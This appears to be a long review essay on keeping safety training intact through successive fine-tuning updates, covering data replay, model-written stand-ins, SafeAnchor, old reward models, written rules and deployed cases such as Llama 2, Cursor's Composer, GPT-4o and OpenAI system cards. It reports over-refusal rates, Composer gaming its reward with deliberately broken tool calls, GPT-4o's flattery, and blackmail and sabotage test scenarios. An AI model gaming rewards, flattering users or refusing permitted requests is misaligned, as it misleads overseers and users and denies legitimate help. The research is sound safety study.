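Even a few hundred stored examples can be expensive if annotators have to review or rewrite every answer, so it would help to know which are most useful. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483. They sorted the pool into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

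Their best all-round method takes only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm, such as violence or fraud. The table compares it with choosing at random from the whole pool. Without any safety examples, the attack success rate was about 58%:

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
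| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection helped at every size, but adding more examples helped more. A random set of 250 examples gave a lower attack success rate than a selected set of 150. Linear interpolation between the random results suggests that 100 selected examples did about as well as 130 random ones, and 150 about as well as 200. For small sets, careful selection therefore had about the same effect as using roughly a third more random examples. Beyond 500, neither selection nor adding examples made much difference, and over-refusal rose as the number of examples grew.

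The main model in this study appears to be the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training. Most of the results therefore show which examples teach a model to refuse, rather than which ones preserve refusals it has already learned. Pham and colleagues also tried the method on chat models with some earlier safety training. With 50 examples, the average harm score for Llama 3 Instruct, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.14 with selection and 1.28 without, so selection seems to help these models too.

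Choosing a good source of examples can matter much more than either selection or volume. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. These are the average attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
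|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random choice | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals from every category | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate, and adding more examples made the models even worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the dataset. A developer's own archive could contain similar noise, such as careless labels and answers that only looked acceptable at the time, so replaying it without checking might be worse than replaying nothing.

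DataRx, the method in the last row, selects examples meant to correct the model's current mistakes. The model answers each stored harmful request, and DataRx uses the model's internal states to score how strongly that answer and the stored refusal each resemble a typical refusal. The model is then trained on the examples with the largest gap between the two scores. A simpler experiment, in which every stored answer was the same one-sentence refusal, supports this approach. Requests that the model currently answered unsafely made better training examples than requests it already refused.

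This suggests that before each update, the developer could test the current model on the archived requests and replay mainly those it now gets wrong. The warfarin pair would stay out of training while the model gave good advice and return if the advice got worse. COPR and LifeAlign do much the same automatically during training, whereas this routine works only if someone runs the check often enough.

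A developer could also combine replay with the filter that Bach and colleagues applied to new examples, as long as the filter did not remove the replayed corrections.

### Keeping an outdated or over-cautious rule

Replay can preserve a model's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour, because output matching holds the model to what it did before. Llama's over-refusal is the clearest example. The original model refused 72.4% of the harmless requests on the harder test. Ordinary fine-tuning happened to remove most of this over-refusal, but output matching left the refusal rate at 74.9%. For the same reason, output matching left Mistral complying with almost half of the harmful requests.

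None of these experiments changed a rule partway through, so we can only infer how replaying examples of an outdated rule would affect the model. Suppose doctors change their advice about missed doses of some drug, and the store still contains an answer based on the old advice. Supervised replay would train the model to give the old answer, contradicting any new feedback based on the new advice. A developer could fix this by rewriting the stored answer.

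With output matching, rewriting the answer might not be enough, because the training target is the earlier model's scores, which still favour the old advice. The developer would have to remove the example or get new scores from a model that had learned the new rule. Output matching is therefore a convenient way to keep a model's general behaviour steady through a series of updates, but a poor choice for topics where the rules are likely to change.

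Supervised replay has a different weakness. It can make a model more cautious than either the old or the new rules require. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment, every stored refusal and every stored answer to a harmless request was correct, yet Mistral ended up refusing two thirds of the harmless requests on the harder test. Checking old labels for errors would not have prevented this. The developer would have to measure over-refusal after each update, then either adjust the number of stored refusals or add more harmless requests like those the model wrongly refuses.

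## Preserving the effect of feedback after the data are gone

A developer can replay old examples only if it still has them. A company may have deleted its feedback under a retention limit, and a company customising another developer's model usually never had the feedback. Either company may still have the model that learned from the feedback, an old reward model, or the rules that annotators followed. Each of these can partly replace the missing data.

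### Examples written by the model itself

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have a safety-trained model write substitutes for its safety data before it learns a new task. They tell the model that it once refused a request on some topic, such as theft or self-harm, and ask it to repeat that request. They also supply the first words of its reply, ending with an opening quotation mark, so that the model continues by writing a request. They do this 512 times for each of 38 topics, producing about 19,500 requests, and then give each one to the model as if a user had sent it.

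The researchers discard requests that are unusually predictable or unpredictable, nearly duplicate others, or have little to do with the topic. A separate safety classifier checks the answers. When it flags an answer as unsafe, the researchers give the model the same request with an instruction to refuse, and store the refusal instead. These stand-ins make up 10% of the fine-tuning examples, and half of them are corrected refusals if there are enough. Generating and cleaning the data takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor.

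Fang and colleagues argue that the stand-ins approximate the original data. The KL divergence between the two sets splits into two parts:

total difference = difference in requests + average difference in answers

The difference in answers should be small, because safety training taught the model to reproduce the original answers. To check the difference in requests, the researchers compared the stand-ins with the published safety data of one model, OLMo 2, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more alike. The stand-ins' requests scored 0.46, against an average of 0.29 for three public safety datasets, and their answers scored 0.65, against 0.24. The stand-ins are clearly closer to the original than the public data are, but 0.46 is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that the requests differ only minimally.

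A rare correction can be lost even when the total difference is small. Suppose one in 1,000 of the original requests concerned missed doses of warfarin, but only one in 100,000 of the stand-ins does. This mismatch adds 0.001 × log(100), or about 0.005, to the difference in requests, but a set of 1,000 stand-ins would have only a 1% chance of including any request about missed doses.

The method would probably miss the warfarin correction anyway, because it collects requests the model refused, and the woman asked a question the model should answer. A developer could ask the model to write questions about medicines instead, but someone would have to think to include missed doses.

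### How well the stand-ins worked

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics and medical exam questions. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over four sets of test requests and, after fine-tuning, over the five tasks:

| Safety examples added | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
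| Before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Stand-ins | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |
| Aegis (public) | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails (public) | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |

OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers released its safety data, so it allows a comparison between the original data and the stand-ins. Replaying the original data gave a rate of 0.60%, about the same as the stand-ins. But fine-tuning had raised the rate by only 0.35 percentage points, so there was little damage for either to prevent.

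The Llama result is more impressive, but most of the improvement came from the classifier's new judgements, not from anything the model retained from its old feedback. Before any filtering or correction, the stand-ins left the rate at 5.91%, hardly better than adding nothing. Filtering the requests and leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and replacing those answers with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. For OLMo 2, which gave few unsafe answers to begin with, the raw stand-ins worked nearly as well as the corrected ones.

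The corrections may also make a model too cautious. Fang and colleagues present as unsafe an answer in which Llama agrees to describe a murder scene for someone writing a crime novel. Many people would want a chatbot to help with that, but the correction step teaches it to refuse. They did not measure over-refusal. Using more stand-ins did not always make the model safer. When stand-ins made up 30% of the mathematics data instead of 10%, Llama's rate of unsafe answers on the hardest test set rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

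### Limiting how each update changes the weights

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, try to preserve safety mainly by restricting the weight changes themselves. They fine-tune a small set of added weights. Before each round, they use 500 safety examples to find the directions in which a change to these weights would most affect the model's answers to those examples. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the effect. If *g* is the change that the new task calls for and the columns of *V* are the protected directions, training uses

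*g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*

which removes the part of the change that lies along those directions. SafeAnchor relaxes this restriction in layers that matter less for safety, so that the model can still learn the task.

Two further parts address damage that the restriction doesn't prevent. An anchoring penalty helps keep the model's answers to the 500 safety examples close to those of the previous version. After each round, a monitor tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If its refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of the safety examples and the new task.

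The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. Their safety score, out of 100, averages the model's refusal rate, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias:

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
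| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

After three subjects, SafeAnchor's average score on the new tasks was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. It preserved safety about as well in all six orders of the first three subjects, and on a Mistral model.

Most of the improvement came from restricting weight changes, which on its own raised the score after three subjects from 43.6 to 82.4. Anchoring added 1.3 points and monitored replay added 1.5. The monitor triggered extra training only three times in 15 updates, so it required little extra computation.

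SafeAnchor still loses about two points per subject, which would add up over dozens of updates. This may be because the anchor is always the previous version, which has already drifted a little, rather than the original. Guo and colleagues also warn that a long series of updates might leave too few unprotected directions for learning anything new. They did not report an over-refusal rate.

The main difficulty for a developer without old data is that SafeAnchor needs its 500 stored examples for finding the protected directions, anchoring the answers and replay. Only the monitor works without them, because it uses its own 200 requests. A developer could calculate the directions once, save them as numbers and delete the examples. The closest test of this is a version that never recalculated the directions. It scored 80.1 instead of 85.2, but it seems to have kept the examples for anchoring and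 replay.

However, the examples don't have to be the original feedback. Guo and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in examples from BeaverTails, the same public dataset that made several of Fang's models much less safe when mixed into training. The two studies used different models and chose different examples, so a developer relying on public data should test it on its own model first. The developer could also replace the original feedback with examples written by the model, though neither study tried this.

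### Keeping the old reward model

A reward model keeps what it learned from preference pairs after the developer deletes them, but it can become less accurate as the policy changes. *D2PO (2024)* tracked a fixed reward model, trained on 50,000 preference pairs, as a policy trained against it. On most tasks, the reward model became worse at telling which of the policy's current answers was better, and at some points it did no better than chance. A reward model that the researchers kept updating with new labels did not decline like this. The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks. In a more realistic chat setting, updating the reward model helped less.

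*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* gives a formal reason for the decline. A reward model that can't represent human judgement perfectly will fit the answers in its training data best and other answers less well. Once the policy writes different answers, the model's fit is no longer the best possible, and even unlimited data about the old policy's answers would not solve the problem. Similarly, in every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores diverged further from the labelling model's once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

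Changing the base model can further reduce an old reward model's usefulness. *RewardBench 2 (2025)* found that RLHF worked much less well when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. If a developer moves to a new base model every year, its old reward model could soon be of little use for training.

The usual remedy is to collect new feedback on the current policy's answers, as researchers at Anthropic did for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2022)*. Others have tried to update the reward model without new labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy (2024)* retrains it using the policy's latest answers. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models (2025)* adapts it to those answers, which helped a policy learn faster when to refuse potentially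 harmful questions. Such methods may still need the old labels, so a developer would have to check before deleting its preference pairs.

No published study appears to have deleted the training pairs, kept the reward model and then measured safety over later updates. Wolf's test of averaging old and new reward models is the closest, but the average always included a reward model trained on new labels, and the test did not cover safety.

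The following argument is therefore reasoning rather than an experimental result. A fixed reward model should be least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data. But if an old fault returns, the bad answers will probably resemble ones that annotators once rejected, so the old reward model should detect them fairly well. It may therefore be more useful for detecting old faults than as a training target. Before each release, it could score the new policy's answers to questions that caused problems in the past, and staff could review the low-scoring answers. Since the policy would not be trained on these scores, it could not learn to exploit them.

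### Writing down the rule

A written rule need not contain personal data, and anyone can read it, correct it or apply it to a new model. It can also be used to write new training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. Claude invented situations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, drafted advice for the user, and then rewrote the advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. In test scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or research sabotage, training on this advice cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. Most of the reduction therefore came from rewriting the advice to fit the constitution, and the process used no stored human labels.

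Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and tested whether the effect survived later training. They applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on such documents. The versions that began better aligned remained better aligned. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so the test doesn't show whether the documents' influence would survive updates that don't include safety training.

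Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented shipping business in which a model chooses crews either by a charter of seven rules or by price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, fine-tuned with 164 of the decisions (2%) replaced by ones that put price before the charter, followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions could still explain the charter and said they preferred following rules to making a profit.

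This result may exaggerate how fragile written principles are. The other 98% of the decisions fitted either motive, so all the clear evidence in the fine-tuning data favoured price, whereas real feedback would usually include some examples that support the principle. Still, the result is uncomfortable for a developer who hopes a document will counteract user ratings that reward flattery. It is also a reason to test what a model does as well as asking it about its rules.

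In another experiment, all the fine-tuning decisions followed the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Training on the documents raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples of them in use. So adding "never advise a double dose to make up for a missed one" to a policy document is probably not enough. The developer should also write a few dozen questions and answers that apply the rule, and include them in training.

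### Choosing a substitute

The options differ in what the developer has to keep and in how they pass on earlier mistakes:

| Substitute | What the developer keeps | What it can preserve | Earlier faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in examples | The earlier model, or examples it wrote | General refusals on chosen topics | Copies over-refusals and any unsafe answers the classifier misses |
| SafeAnchor | 500 safety examples, 200 test requests and the previous version | General refusals, with a slow decline | Anchoring copies the previous version's answers |
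| Old reward model | The reward model | Judgements about answers like those it trained on | Keeps mistaken and outdated labels |
| Written rules with new examples | A document | Any correction that someone wrote down | Copies none directly, but the rule itself may be wrong or incomplete |

Any method that uses an earlier model's outputs can inherit that model's faults, as output matching did in the experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Written rules avoid this, and they are the only option here that would reliably cover something as specific as the warfarin correction, but someone has to notice the lesson and record it while the feedback still exists. Stand-ins are a reasonable way to preserve refusals that nobody wrote rules for. A developer legally allowed to keep even 1–2% of its old preference pairs may need these methods less, since a sample of that size prevented a good deal of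 forgetting in the COPR experiment.

### Whether a stand-in respects the deletion

If a developer deleted feedback because the rules had changed, replacement data from the old model could bring the outdated rules back. The developer would have to check the data against the new rules before training on them.

If the developer deletes the data for privacy, a stand-in could expose the same information by repeating the original. Fang and colleagues rely on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, and earlier researchers have extracted such data from models word for word. If the woman's message about warfarin named her clinic, a model trained on it might reproduce the name in a stand-in. In their evaluation, Fang and colleagues treat close resemblance to the original data as a success, but here it would be a warning sign. The developer could compare the stand-ins with the original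 messages and remove close matches, but only before deleting the originals. Afterwards, it could only search the stand-ins for personal details in general.

Withdrawn consent is harder to deal with because the woman may not want the company to keep benefiting from her conversation, even if nobody could recognise her in what remains. A stand-in without personal details might fall outside the GDPR's erasure rules and still defeat her purpose, because models trained after she asked for deletion would still learn from her conversation through it. An example written from a general rule about missed doses has a much weaker connection to her, since a pharmacist could have supplied the same rule without seeing her message.

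## What the records of deployed models show

Developers sometimes describe how their models changed from one version to the next. These accounts concern real products, but they are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments because several things usually changed at once and the developer chose what to disclose.

### Llama 2's lost rhymes

Meta's Llama 2 chat model got worse at one skill when its developers trained it on only the most recent material, and recovered when they brought older material back. Meta trained five successive versions, V1 to V5, using over a million comparisons between pairs of answers, which annotators made in weekly batches. The early versions learned by rejection sampling, in which each version imitated the previous model's highest-scoring answers.

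Up to V3, these answers came only from the version immediately before, so V3 learned from none of V1's. Researchers who read V3's output noticed that it struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming poems, a skill unrelated to safety. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but gives no figures.

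Meta had kept its human feedback. Its helpfulness reward model eventually trained on all the helpfulness comparisons, and its safety reward model on all the safety comparisons. But Meta had left out answers written by older models, and a reward model can only select from the answers it receives. Suppose V2 writes a properly rhymed poem 5% of the time and the developer samples ten answers to each request. For about 60% of the requests, none of the ten will rhyme properly, however accurate the reward model is. If V1 rhymed properly 20% of the time, adding ten of its answers would reduce that share to about 6%.

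The loss has two possible explanations. V3's training may have overwritten an ability stored in the weights, which is catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, and Meta's researchers cite earlier work on it. Or V3 may never have learned to rhyme well, because V2's answers contained too few good examples. In a passing remark about sampling, the researchers describe the process as "always starting from the base model on each new RLHF version". This favours the second explanation, because if V3 restarted from the base model, it never had V2's weights to overwrite.

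The remark doesn't settle whether the new version lost the ability to rhyme or was never taught it. "Base model" could mean the pre-trained model or the one that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Either might have been able to rhyme, and training on V2's answers could have damaged that ability. Adding old answers would help under either explanation, so the recovery doesn't show which is right. The difference matters because protecting the weights, as SafeAnchor does, cannot give the new version an ability it was never taught.

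Llama 2's overall scores were rising at the time. According to Meta's own reward models, it overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and harmlessness after V3, the version with the rhyming problem.

### What other developers keep

Llama 3's reward model was trained on all the preference data, but DPO used mostly the latest batches. This split makes sense because old answers matter more in DPO, which trains the policy on them directly.

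The newsletter Interconnects counts six rounds of preference data for Llama 3.1, compared with five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. It suggests that the rounds are mostly practical, because annotation companies deliver data in batches and small training runs let developers check early whether a project is on track. It also mentions a failed attempt at the AI company Hugging Face to reuse preference data collected for one model on another. The data contract was small, but the failure fits the view that old preference data becomes less useful when the model changes.

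In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected fresh comparisons of their latest models' answers about once a week. They mixed these with the existing data, then trained new reward models and policies. The weekly comparisons covered only helpfulness, and none came from attempts to provoke harmful answers. If the team had trained on them alone, the reward model would have had no human judgements about harmlessness.

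Bai and colleagues also trained models on two datasets of the same size, one with only older comparisons and one with a mix of older and newer ones. People preferred the model trained on the mix. Fresh feedback therefore helped even without more data, but they did not test a model trained on fresh feedback alone.

Nie and colleagues took a similar approach with Meta's social chat models. They rebuilt the rejection-sampling data for each version from the latest user traffic, but trained each new reward model on every batch of comparisons so far. The policy's training mix also included Meta's internal safety data and the data used to post-train Llama 3.1, so it never consisted only of fresh conversations.

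Nie and colleagues' reward models show why a developer needs new comparisons as well as old ones. The September 2024 model agreed with annotators on only 57.5% of December's pairs, while the December model did equally well on both months' pairs. Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to changing their annotation guidelines as little as possible. A developer that had rewritten its guidelines in October might not get the same result.

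Other recent recipes reuse less old data. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a family of Chinese language models whose developers apply DPO in three rounds, collecting new preference pairs from the latest models each time. They also merge models trained on different versions of the DPO data, which could let an older dataset keep some influence after the developers have moved on to a newer one.

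In *Rufus-Air* (2026), developers trained an open model on old prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but did not use the dataset's answers or human labels for this training. The model wrote new answers, and a recent open reward model scored them.

Reusing old prompts avoids much of the staleness problem, because a question about a missed warfarin dose is still useful after the stored answers become outdated. But what the chatbot learns from the question depends on the reward model. If the new reward model gave a higher score to an answer recommending a double dose, training on the old question would make the chatbot worse.

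### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor relies on recent feedback more heavily than any of these developers. Coding models usually learn in simulated programming environments, which can reproduce a computer quite well but not the person using it. To avoid simulating users, Jackson and colleagues trained Composer, Cursor's coding model, on its interactions with real ones. Each five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.

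The speed matters because users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality, so each update already needs a large batch of them to make progress. Jackson and colleagues argue that using reactions to an older checkpoint would make training harder still and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if a slightly older version wrote too few comments, its users' complaints could push a newer version to add more even when it already wrote enough.

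In a test on live users, Composer 1.5 improved modestly on all three measures the team reported, which covered usefulness and speed but not safety. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and the team originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it.

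A simple calculation shows the incentive. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point and a failed one loses 1. If the probability of success is *p*, then

expected reward = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 points on average. A broken call that is excluded from training scores 0, so breaking the call scores better whenever an honest attempt has less than a 50% chance of success. The team fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

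This is an unusually direct case of discarded feedback causing bad behaviour. It differs from the usual worry about old feedback because the team discarded examples by type rather than age, and because the behaviour was new rather than one that earlier training had removed.

The second exploit used the same loophole in a less obvious way. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward gave no incentive to stop asking. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply. The team noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

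Before releasing a checkpoint, Cursor runs it through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. These tests should catch sudden failures but may miss slow ones if the team compares each checkpoint only with the last. A year at this pace would produce about 1,750 checkpoints. If each one lost 0.1% of what remained of a correction, about 17% of the correction would be left after a year. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed version from months earlier would make the decline much easier to see.

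### The flattering version of GPT-4o

GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, and no feedback had to be deleted for that to happen. OpenAI's explanation is that new training signals weakened the influence of an older one.

The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The new reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

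Adding a signal can reverse a model's preferences even if the old signal stays exactly the same. In a simplified version,

total reward = *w* × primary reward + (1 − *w*) × user rating

where *w* is the weight on the primary reward. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 1 point higher. With *w* at 1, the honest answer leads by 2 points. With *w* at 0.5, it still leads by 0.5. With *w* at 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights.

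OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The offline evaluations did not reveal it, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about changes in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that work into a test for new releases. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

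The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and users' comments had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

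OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Replaying old feedback is a different remedy, because a rating from two years ago may record only the user's immediate reaction to an answer, not a later judgement of whether it helped.

The evidence for dilution is OpenAI's early assessment, which is plausible, and the company had access to the training data and the rewards. But the rollback undid every change at once, so the model's recovery doesn't show which change caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update without the user ratings, or with the primary reward restored to its earlier influence. Its public accounts describe no such test.

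Meta's social chat model had a milder failure that also involved too much trust in one measure. Nie and colleagues judged each version partly by how often a reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's. The twelfth version won 70.7% of these comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on conversations with testers inside the company. Those internal conversations gave Meta a second check, which OpenAI lacked for flattery. After release, the twelfth version's depth of engagement was 2.9% lower than the earlier version's. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the user data used to train the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

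OpenAI changed its release process after the episode. It now treats problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and said it would add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it still had the previous version. An old checkpoint retains everything the model had learned by then, including what it learned from feedback that has since disappeared, but going back to it loses every later improvement.

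The speed of the response also depended on the kind of fault. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where any of ChatGPT's about 500 million weekly users could notice it. A dangerous answer about a rare drug combination would produce few reports, as with the corrected faults discussed earlier, and might remain in the model for months.

### Safety declines in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety tests, with many of its new models. Several cards from 2025 and 2026 show declines in scores from one version of ChatGPT's Instant model to the next. The score is the share of answers that do not break OpenAI's policies. The tests use difficult conversations based on real ones, many chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, so failures are far more common in the tests than in ordinary use.

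One of these declines followed soon after a deliberate correction. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated its default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that version with the one from August. The score for conversations involving possible delusions, psychosis or mania rose from 27.3% to 92.6%, and the score for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

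The next version lost part of that improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on mental health, down from 94.4% for the October model, so the failure rate roughly doubled. On emotional reliance it scored 94.5%, down from 98.6%. The August model scored 25.1% and 68.8% on the same tests, so GPT-5.1 Instant kept about 91% of the improvement on mental health and 86% on emotional reliance.

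OpenAI gave no cause. It may have trained the new version on less of the material behind the October update, or other training may have weakened that material's effect. The October scores may also have been unusually high because OpenAI created the two tests for that launch and may have tuned the model with similar conversations in mind.

Early measurements from real use were less worrying than the offline results. They suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. The offline test conversations are usually very long, and OpenAI fills the earlier turns with bad answers from past models. These tests therefore partly measure whether a new model will continue an old model's bad behaviour, a situation that few real conversations present.

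Later versions declined in other areas. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports lower scores for hate and harassment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports declines on sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) on gore and sexual content. The table shows these alongside the November results:

| Change of version | Test | Earlier version | Later version |
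|---|---|---|---|
| October model to GPT-5.1 Instant | Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| October model to GPT-5.1 Instant | Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 Instant | Harassment | 83.6% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant | Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Instant | Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant | Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% |
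| GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 Instant | Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% |

The table leaves out the improvements, some of which were large. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant's score on nonviolent crime rose from 83.2% to 92.1%. Each update made the model safer in some areas and less safe in others, much as Ung and colleagues' later training affected some demographic groups more than others.

Each row compares two versions within one card, which is the only safe way to read these scores. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 65.6% on nonviolent crime in the March 2026 card and 90.7% in the May one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change over time. A model's name can also cover several versions. The web edition of the GPT-5.3 card says that OpenAI tested the version released on February 26 and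 keeps revising its models.

Some of the declines could be chance. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts where one version passed and the other failed. Suppose 24 results changed, 18 for the worse and 6 for the better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. By this test, the declines on gore and sexual content were statistically significant, but the decline on hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, was not.

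A test against the previous version can miss a gradual decline. In the same card, the score for sexual content involving minors fell at every step, from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0% for the versions that followed. OpenAI tested only the last drop, from 84.5% to 81.0%, and found it was not significant. A comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant would have tested the whole decline.

OpenAI also runs these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, including one meant to stop graphic sexual content from reaching users. The declines are therefore better evidence about the model's own training than about what users saw.

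### Possible causes

Only one of these cards even partly explains a decline. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for help with illegal activities, which OpenAI planned to investigate.

The cards also contain very little detail about training data. Those for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant have nearly the same general description, which lists public information, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. An outsider cannot tell from this whether OpenAI kept the feedback used for earlier corrections, replaced it or gave it less weight.

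A general shift towards answering rather than refusing could explain some of the results. OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and a model trained to do that may also answer more requests that it should refuse. An over-refusal rate would help to test this, but the card doesn't include one. The shift can't be the whole explanation, since the same model became much better at handling requests about nonviolent crime.

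The health results for GPT-5.3 Instant come closest to the warfarin example. Its overall score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, fell only slightly, from 55.4% to 54.1%. But the model did 10.1 points worse on criteria about emergencies, especially on when to ask for more information before sending someone to a doctor, though it did 4.4 points better at asking for important missing information in general. OpenAI did not say why this happened either.

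### Old failures as test questions

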